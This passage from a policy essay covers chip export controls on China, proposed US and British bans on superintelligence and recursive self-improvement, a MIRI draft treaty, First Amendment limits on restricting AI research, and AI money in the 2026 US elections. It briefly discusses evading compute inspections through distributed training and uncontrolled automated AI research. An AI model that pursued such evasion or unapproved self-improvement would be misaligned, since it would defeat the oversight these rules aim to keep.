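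Domestic chips have not made up for the missing imports. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, and its best is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's expected output is 880,000, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which the American controls also cover. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

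A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the restrictions (Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*). The production figures contradict this, but Chinese chips can do useful work. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Developers still tend to prefer Nvidia for training because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

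### What China might have done without the controls

A rough calculation suggests that, with free access to chips, China would have had a little more than twice as much computing power at the end of 2025. Before the rules tightened in 2023, China and a few smaller restricted markets accounted for a fifth to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If China had obtained a fifth of them, it would have had about 4.4 million, compared with the 1.9 million in the middle column of the table.

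Over the past decade, the leading developers have roughly quadrupled their training compute every year, or doubled it every six months. If that pace continues, the controls set Chinese developers back by a little over half a year in training compute.

The delay in what their models can do is probably shorter. A few months seems the most reasonable estimate, though the true figure could be close to zero or as much as a year. Chinese developers could rent computing abroad until November 2026, and they could copy part of what the leaders had discovered. China's six leading AI firms also earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they might not have been able to afford twice as many chips. The gap narrowed between 2025 and 2026, while the controls were in force, which is hard to reconcile with a delay of several years. This does not prove the controls failed,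 since the gap might otherwise have closed completely.

Delaying research in China does not necessarily delay it worldwide. Manufacturers could not meet demand for AI chips in these years, so many of the chips China did not get went to other buyers, most of them American. The controls may even have sped up frontier research in the United States. They also gave China a reason to build its own chip industry, as Huang had warned. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, DeepSeek is preparing to order Huawei chips for a data centre of about one gigawatt, which could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. If Chinese factories eventually supply enough good chips, the United States will no longer be able to repeat the restriction.

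## The 2025–2026 proposals to ban superintelligence

The chip controls slow developers in a rival country and leave their research legal. Since 2025 legislators in Washington and London have also proposed laws to restrain developers at home, but none has passed. The most ambitious is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September.

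### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily halt work on the largest models, and forbid systems of any size that show certain dangerous abilities.

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. A model that equalled human professionals in most fields but surpassed them in few would meet the first definition but not the second. Much would also depend on whether a court compared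 the model with an average person or with the best expert in each field. Both versions separately cover a system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government.

The sponsors' section-by-section summary applies the temporary halt to systems trained on 10^25 operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) gives the limit as "more than" 10^25. A thousand chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, doing useful work 40 per cent of the time, would take about nine and a half months to perform that many operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice as many to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the limit is far below what the largest current models use. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure, but only to decide which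 models carry extra safety duties.

The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules, so it would have no fixed length. A president who supported the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty, while one who opposed it would have every reason to fill the department quickly with officials who favoured weak rules, which would undermine the law without repealing it.

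After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a federal charter. It would have to give regulators full access to its systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, and get approval before releasing a model. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Frontier training would then require a license, and by Stigler's reasoning the leading firms might come to favor that requirement.

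Casar told reporters that the bill also bans "AI building AI", or recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the bill's text, without a definition. The bill instead bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any of six "precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Stan reports that the sponsors' summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign, which sounds much milder than a ban on possession.

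This part of the bill could affect models that people already use. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill's sponsors say in their press release that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading laboratories' current systems.

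Casar's assurance that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT" is hard to reconcile with that reading. The best defence of it is that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a company might keep selling a modified version of its model. That could work for knowledge of viruses but would be much harder for AI research, because a model that is good at programming is already good at a large part of that research.

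The sponsors modelled the penalties on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would lose their charters and have to surrender their technology for destruction, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to the summary, "persons" in general could face up to 20 years in prison. Tom's Guide reports that prison terms would apply only to certain decision-makers at companies and individuals without a company who violate the law recklessly. If that is right, ordinary engineers at a chartered company would not risk prison, even though they are much easier to deter than a founder who expects to make a billion dollars.

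The Senate bill, S. 5493, and the House version, H.R. 10538, were both still in committee in November 2026. They will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though the sponsors could introduce them again. Casar now also wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support. Its chances depend on the new Congress and on the money and public opinion that shaped the 2026 elections.

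### A British bill with longer sentences

A few weeks before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British Parliament. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill. Private member's bills like this one very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

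ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not mention human intelligence. It is closer to what the bill's supporters fear, but nobody could safely test whether a system can neutralise an army, so the draft relies on "precursors", which inspectors can observe earlier.

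The draft would require the largest suppliers of computing power to record who uses it, how much and for what, but it sets no numerical limit on training compute. It lists four skills: breaking into computers, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions against material improvements in these skills, such as filtering the training data. The precautions would also have to cover harmless abilities that are likely to improve a listed skill indirectly. Getting better at programming makes a model better at breaking into computers, so strict rules could restrict most progress in general-purpose models. However, the draft requires the burden on a developer to be proportionate to the risk.

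The draft would make automated AI research a crime in itself. An AI system must not carry out a substantial part of the research with "material autonomy", meaning that it influences the aims or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. This is more precise than the American wording. However, the draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for the four skills but has no such clause for automated research, so an engineer who approved every stage without reading the plans might keep the company within the law.

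Under the draft, an individual who developed superintelligence, or took part in automated AI research, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and would lose the models and equipment involved. Anyone who took part in the offence, including an employee, would be guilty unless they did not intend to, could not reasonably have known and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Employees who reported a violation in good faith could receive immunity, which gives them a further reason to report.

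Under the draft, inspectors could enter offices and data centres, but not private homes. A person would commit no offence solely through activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom, so Google DeepMind, which is based in London, could continue its research if it moved the work abroad. It would have to move much of the management too, because the draft applies where a substantial part of the "organisational steps" takes place in the UK.

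### Narrower American bills and a draft treaty

Sanders tried to limit the construction of AI data centres before he tried to ban what companies do in them. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, would forbid anyone to build or upgrade AI data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from harmful AI products. Companies could still train models in their existing data centres, and could divert chips from serving customers to do so, but their training compute has been growing so fast that they would soon run short. The bill also addresses relocation by restricting exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections.

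The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers to put certain models through a government testing programme before deploying them, but it would not halt any research. It covers models trained on more than 10^26 operations, ten times the limit in Sanders and Casar's bill, though the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the tests would include realistic attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and the government would also study options for extreme cases, including nationalisation. Developers who deployed a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. In the earlier example, a fine of $1 million a day was far too small to deter a profitable training run.

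Other bills of 2026 would also regulate developers without stopping them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model posed a catastrophic risk. Each bill has sponsors from both parties.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants superintelligence research halted worldwide, published a draft treaty in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

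With 16 such chips at 40 per cent utilisation, a developer would need 18 days for 10^22 operations and almost five years for 10^24. A small hidden cluster could not produce a frontier model by present methods, but it could run many experiments in search of better ones, so the treaty also restricts research. Members would prohibit work that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. For instance, a method for training large models on widely scattered chips would let developers evade inspectors who look for big data centres.

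The table sets out what the main proposals would leave lawful.

| | Small-scale research | Publication | Work abroad | Models already released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, unless the system shows a precursor trait | No ban reported | Left to treaties and export controls | Not if they show a precursor trait |
| British draft | Yes, unless it automates AI research or recklessly risks superintelligence | Yes, unless it helps to develop superintelligence | Yes, if wholly abroad | Yes, unless a minister orders a halt |
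| Data centre moratorium | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with limits on chip exports | Yes |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Yes | Papers yes, the largest models only after testing | Yes, but with testing before deployment in the US | Yes, up to 10^26 operations |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes, outside the restricted fields | Not in the restricted fields | Only in countries outside the treaty | Yes |

Only MIRI's treaty is designed to control algorithmic research as a whole. The American and British bills mainly control companies, computers and finished systems. They would leave most academics free to look for more efficient training methods, and those methods would gradually weaken any fixed limit on training compute.

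### Whether the United States could restrict research papers

If the United States joined a treaty like MIRI's, Congress would have to pass a law against some research. That law might conflict with the First Amendment, which protects scientific writing as well as political opinion. Mark and Scher (2025), who examined how far American law would allow restrictions on AI research, think algorithms are probably protected speech but model weights, the trained parameters, are probably not.

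An engineer can learn how to do something by reading an algorithm, even one written as computer code. A computer can run a model's weights, but a person who reads them learns almost nothing. The distinction is imperfect because researchers publish weights partly so that others can study them, and a court might treat that as communication. If weights are not speech, however, the government could restrict their release or export much as it restricts other dangerous goods.

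In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of some closed models trained using more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted weights that developers had already published for anyone to download. A new administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply, and no court ruled on it.

The government might control algorithms by classifying them as secret. Its own employees and contractors agree to such secrecy when they take the job, and courts enforce those agreements. Researchers at private companies and universities have made no such agreement, so Mark and Scher regard classifying private research as a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified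 censoring them in advance.

The best precedent for such a law is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954. It makes information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel "restricted data" as soon as anyone creates it, even someone with no connection to the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Congress could treat a class of AI algorithms the same way and let the Attorney General ask a court to block publication.

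When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, the government had just developed the atomic bomb in secret, employed most of the people who understood it and controlled the uranium. AI companies and universities have published their methods for decades, and translation software and spam filters use the same methods. A law that classified every important improvement to these methods from the moment of discovery would cover far more people and far more harmless work than the Act does. It is also uncertain whether the Act is constitutional when applied to private citizens, because only one case has seriously tested it.

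*United States v. Progressive* began in 1979, when The Progressive, a left-wing magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret documents and had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article in March, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would only delay an article. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and The Progressive published the article in November.

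No higher court ruled on the judge's decision, so it is a weak precedent. It suggests that a judge may accept a prior restraint when the feared harm is immense. That would help a government that could persuade the court that an algorithm was about as dangerous as a hydrogen bomb. The case also shows that such an order achieves little once other people can work out the secret themselves. The restraint lasted about six months, and one on AI research might not last even that long, because several laboratories often pursue the same idea.

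The encryption cases of the 1990s are closer to AI because they concerned software. The American government treated strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them, as a munition. Exporting it required a licence, and putting code on the internet could count as export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and sued in 1995. A federal appeals court ruled 2–1 in May 1999 that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint on scientific expression. The court soon withdrew the decision so that more of its judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. That April another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read.

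The courts disagreed. In 1996 a judge in Washington rejected a challenge by Philip Karn, whom the State Department had allowed to export a book containing encryption code but not the same code on a disk. The speech argument did not defeat the controls by itself. Software companies and banks also wanted them removed, because customers abroad could buy strong encryption from foreign suppliers. The government weakened both the encryption controls and the H20 rule after an industry complained that it was losing sales to competitors.

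In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech. It still upheld an order against posting the program, because the law was aimed at what the program did when run, not at the ideas it expressed. By this reasoning, Congress might forbid people to run or distribute particular training software while leaving them free to describe how it works.

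Limits on training compute, chips and data centres are much easier to defend legally, because they regulate large industrial operations. Congress could also forbid certain experiments without censoring papers about them, and agencies could attach conditions to research grants, as the NIH did with recombinant DNA. Researchers could still publish ideas that nobody in the country was allowed to test on a large scale. The restrictions would seriously hinder frontier research, where many ideas need expensive tests, but readers in other countries could test those ideas.

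### Vague crimes, lost benefits and work abroad

Reason's objection to the words "could lead to" is the critics' best argument against the text of Sanders and Casar's bill. Almost any improvement in AI could eventually lead to superintelligence, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is unclear about what it forbids. The penalties make the problem worse, because a developer could go to prison for recklessly ignoring a risk that experts dispute. Landes adds that Democrats may not unite behind a bill with 20-year sentences.

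Engineers can calculate in advance whether a training run will exceed a limit of 10^25 operations, but the limit is a poor measure of danger, because a large model may be harmless and a small one dangerous. The sponsors expect the new department to turn their general terms into rules and tests, which would answer much of the objection to those terms after the pause. They would do better to delay the penalties for precursor traits until those rules exist, too. Casar's skinny bill could be clearer if it used the British definition of autonomous research and also covered careless approvals.

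Critics also object that a ban would give up what AI might achieve. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. This objection is stronger for medicine than for corporate revenue, because patients cannot get back the years they lose to a delay. A specialised biology model could be illegal even below the limit on training compute, if the knowledge that helps it design medicines also helps it design biological weapons.

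Sobel replied that AI promises "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity" but that superintelligence is different, because nobody knows how to control it. The sponsors of the American bill point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if safeguards fell behind, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Some employees of AI companies also support a ban, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who called it "a positive change for the foreseeable future" in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

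The case for a pause depends heavily on the size of the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that a two-year pause delayed treatments that would save 100,000 lives a year, so 200,000 more people died. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the pause would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than one in 40,000. Anyone who takes the warnings seriously will consider that a small reduction. But a critic can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that a pause would reduce the danger at all, especially if less careful developers carried on elsewhere.

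An American pause would leave Chinese developers free to continue. They trail by an average of seven months, and if they kept up their pace, they would catch up with the leading American models and then overtake them. However long the pause lasted, it would set back the world's most capable model by only about seven months.

The delay could be longer, because Chinese developers also learn from American models and train partly on American chips. The bill makes export controls part of American policy for that reason. Sanders also urged Trump to negotiate a pause with President Xi Jinping, as Ronald Reagan had with Mikhail Gorbachev over nuclear weapons. On the day the sponsors introduced the bill, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that their companies would slow down if safety required it. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific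 panel on AI, told the council that the race was "the product of choices" and not a law of nature. Trump had rejected international regulation of AI the day before.

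## Industry money and public opinion in the 2026 US elections

The American bills need votes in Congress to become law, and in 2026 the owners of AI companies and their investors spent heavily on congressional races. If the sceptic's fourth premise is right, that money should have kept restrictions from passing. The midterm elections of 3 November are only a partial test, because the two big AI funding networks were not arguing about a ban.

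### Two networks of donors

Leading the Future and Public First both work through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which supports light AI regulation under a single national standard, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to support stricter rules (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

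By September 2026 the non-profit at the centre of Public First had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic stipulated that its gifts could not be spent on elections. This restriction is weak because a group that receives money for public education can spend more of its other money on candidates.

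The networks are closer on policy than their advertising suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that both want some safeguards. They disagree mainly about whether a federal law should override state laws, though Carson would accept an override if the federal law were comprehensive.

Published totals for their spending differ because journalists counted different things at different times. CNBC found at least $44 million spent on House and Senate candidates by the end of June. For the whole campaign, Sataua cites a tracker that counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. NDTV Profit gives a combined $117 million, with at least $54 million from Leading the Future and more than $63 million from Public First, which reported its own figure. The $117 million probably includes money for allied committees and for state contests,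 such as the $2 million Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race.

Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 had won when NDTV Profit reported, with two races uncalled. Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed won. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Some of the candidates it backed may also disappoint it. Byron Donalds, its candidate in Florida, came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each written a major state AI law.

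### How the RAISE Act lost its strongest parts

The most expensive fight of the campaign began with a New York law. In June 2025 both houses of the state legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes had sponsored. The act left research and training legal but barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

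A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on the condition that the legislature later amends it. Governor Kathy Hochul has demanded such changes to about one bill in seven, according to MultiState. This time she proposed replacing nearly the whole text with a weaker California law, which California legislators had already changed at AI developers' request (City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025)). She signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after its sponsors accepted a compromise, and the amendments became law in March 2026. The table is based on the comparison in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

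| | As passed in 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Allowed, but developers must publish how they handle catastrophic risks |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Developers covered | Those that spend over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
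| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The change to a revenue threshold exempts a start-up that has raised billions but sells nothing. But the sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, which Hochul had wanted to extend to 15 days, and won a new state office that can make further rules.

*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that Hochul's stated reason for the changes was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The sponsors complained that technology companies had spent millions of dollars on lobbying. Industry groups that had held fundraisers for her also pressed for the changes, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. She may well have wanted New York's rules to match California's for its own sake,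 but the result is close to what the sceptic would predict. The bill passed despite the industry's opposition, but the only clause that could have kept a model off the market was removed before the law took effect.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores was also running in the Democratic primary for a safe congressional seat in Manhattan. In November 2025 Leading the Future made him its first target, although he was far from leading a crowded field (Weigel 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). The group supported the final RAISE Act but opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the tougher version. It spent about $8.1 million against him, more than eight times the largest fine a developer can now receive for a first violation of the Act.

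Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts the support from all groups that favour AI safety rules at $19 million. Total outside spending came to more than $40 million, including $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg for another candidate, Micah Lasher.

Lasher won on 23 June with 39 per cent of the vote. Bores came second with 34 per cent, according to West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our Time”*.

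It is hard to credit Leading the Future with this result, because Lasher was the favourite and had the support of Hochul and of the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, argued that Bores had polled in single digits until the attacks made him famous (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Calvin has an interest in saying so, but Bores did finish much higher than he began. The industry also gained little from Lasher's victory. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supports a moratorium on building data centres, and said on election night that he would not take his cues from either AI camp.

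Leading the Future may have cared more about influencing other politicians than about the seat itself. The researcher Molly White, who runs the tracker that Sataua cites, described such spending as a message to candidates who are considering support for stricter rules (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Legislators who expect to face $8 million of hostile advertising for sponsoring a bill have a reason not to sponsor it.

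The attack also caused trouble for the donors. Employees of OpenAI objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit, and in October the investor Ron Conway announced that he would not donate again. OpenAI's Sam Altman concluded that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

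### Money in safe seats

After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) combined federal spending records with independent ratings of each race and found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. The networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

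Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future's explanation was that money is more effective in primaries, where it can make an unknown candidate familiar and influence their views on AI early. Both explanations could be true, and the group may simply be saving the unspent money for 2028, when it plans to campaign again.

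Its largest expenditure on a close race was the $4.8 million that its Republican arm and a closely linked committee, Building the Future, spent to support Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 to 46.7 per cent, in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Democrats did well across the country that night, so AI may not have decided the race, but the spending gave Andrews something to attack.

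This still fits Stigler's theory, which depends on inattentive voters. Few New Yorkers followed the negotiations that weakened the RAISE Act, but by November many more people had an opinion about AI.

### What the exit polls measured

Two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported that over half of voters considered AI data centres a major factor, though not the most important one.

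These figures probably overstate how many votes AI changed, since people asked about a single issue can call it major even if it didn't affect their vote. According to Rogelberg, when Blue Rose Research had voters rate 39 issues earlier in the year, AI ranked 29th, although it had risen faster than any other issue. Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

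A Gallup survey of September 2025 found that 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. A respondent could easily accept that delay and still oppose a ban. Still, such broad support for rules gives politicians more reason to fear voters. Alex Jacquez, of the progressive group Groundwork Collective, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of the voters than of pro-AI spending.

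### The votes on data centres

On the same day, people in ten states voted directly on data centres. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that CNBC counted 41 local measures, of which the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected compulsory public hearings on large industrial projects. Other trackers counted 45 or 46 measures, and some results were incomplete when first reported.

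The ballot measures on data centres ranged from advisory questions to permanent bans. Urbana and Hubbard, in Ohio, banned data centres outright with 76 and 77 per cent of the vote (Engadget, *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*). Four other Ohio towns banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban*, 2026).

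A campaign group opposed to the industry estimated that the industry and its allies outspent the residents by about 100 to 1, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The industry's defeats would be striking even if its spending advantage were much smaller.

Wilson's scheme helps to explain these local measures. People near a proposed data centre expect noise, a changed landscape and pressure on their water supply, so a local ban gives them a concentrated benefit and therefore a reason to organise. Citizens' petitions started more than half of the measures. Once a measure is on the ballot, supporting it takes almost no effort, since the voter is already at the polling station. The company also has a lot at stake, but it can build in another town, which limits how much any one vote matters to it. AI users elsewhere might lose very slightly from a ban, but they cannot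 vote in Urbana.

The benefits of a national limit on frontier training would be spread thinly across many people, and the few companies affected could not avoid it by moving to another American town. Successful opposition to data centres is therefore weak evidence that people would organise for such a limit.

The voters were also mostly concerned with things other than research. Trapnell lists their worries as water and electricity, land, noise and the strain on local utilities. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Capital B that people almost always brought up their utility bills. A town's ban on large data centres applies to those that stream films as well as those that train frontier models, and owners of existing data centres elsewhere can still train whatever models they like. Dislike of AI did add to the opposition, since CBS News found that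 people who think AI is harmful are also the ones who do not want a data centre nearby.

Local bans have hardly slowed construction so far. More than 300 were in force across the country, but they had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027 (Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*). Even the 25-megawatt limit allows large training runs. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, 25 megawatts can run nearly 18,000 of them, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over five months.

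Statewide limits would matter more. Democrats who had campaigned partly on a moratorium won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, and Texas accounts for about a quarter of the US data-centre capacity due to open by 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Analysts quoted in the article thought tighter rules were more likely than broad bans, and expected some projects to move to other states.

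### Calls to slow down from inside the industry

Some of the people who build AI want the government to restrain them. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 that asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

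In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed requiring risk assessments and outside testing, letting the government block risky training, and making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and the wait would be modest. If a company produced such a model once a year, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle from 12 months to 15 at most, and less if the company used the time for other work.

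David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. The charge is plausible for the testing and paperwork, which favour large companies, as drug trials do. It fits the waiting period less well, because a rule that holds back whoever has the strongest model gives rivals time to catch up. One would also expect Amodei's position from a firm in the two-firm table, where each firm gains from stopping only if its competitor has to stop too.

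That makes the White House a bigger obstacle than the super PACs. Binding foreign rivals requires a government willing to negotiate with other countries, and Trump rejected international regulation of AI at the United Nations in September. His administration has also resisted state rules. A week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump signed an order intended to override state AI laws (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025)). The White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia refused to back down on AI safety and won a seat in the state Senate.

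### What a fight over a ban would change

A campaign against a ban would probably be much larger than anything in 2026. Leading the Future's $54 million is about 0.14 per cent of the financing round OpenAI announced in March 2025, and its donors were resisting rules that their companies could have operated under. Anthropic would have as much to lose from a ban on frontier training as OpenAI, so some of the money that supported Bores might instead be spent opposing a ban. The defeats of 2026 therefore do not show that voters could overcome a united industry.

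The industry could also block a ban without winning elections. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the vote that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". A president can also veto what does pass. Opponents of a ban would need only 41 senators or one president, whatever the exit polls found. But these obstacles also protect existing restrictions. Republicans in Congress have repeatedly tried and failed to override state AI laws, as Leading the Future's donors would like them to do. What is left of the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

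## What the cases have in common and how machine learning differs

The 2026 elections showed who would fund a fight over AI research, but not whether a ban would hold once passed. The best evidence on that comes from other technologies. Two on Grace's list, nuclear power and geoengineering, went unused in many places despite enormous possible gains.

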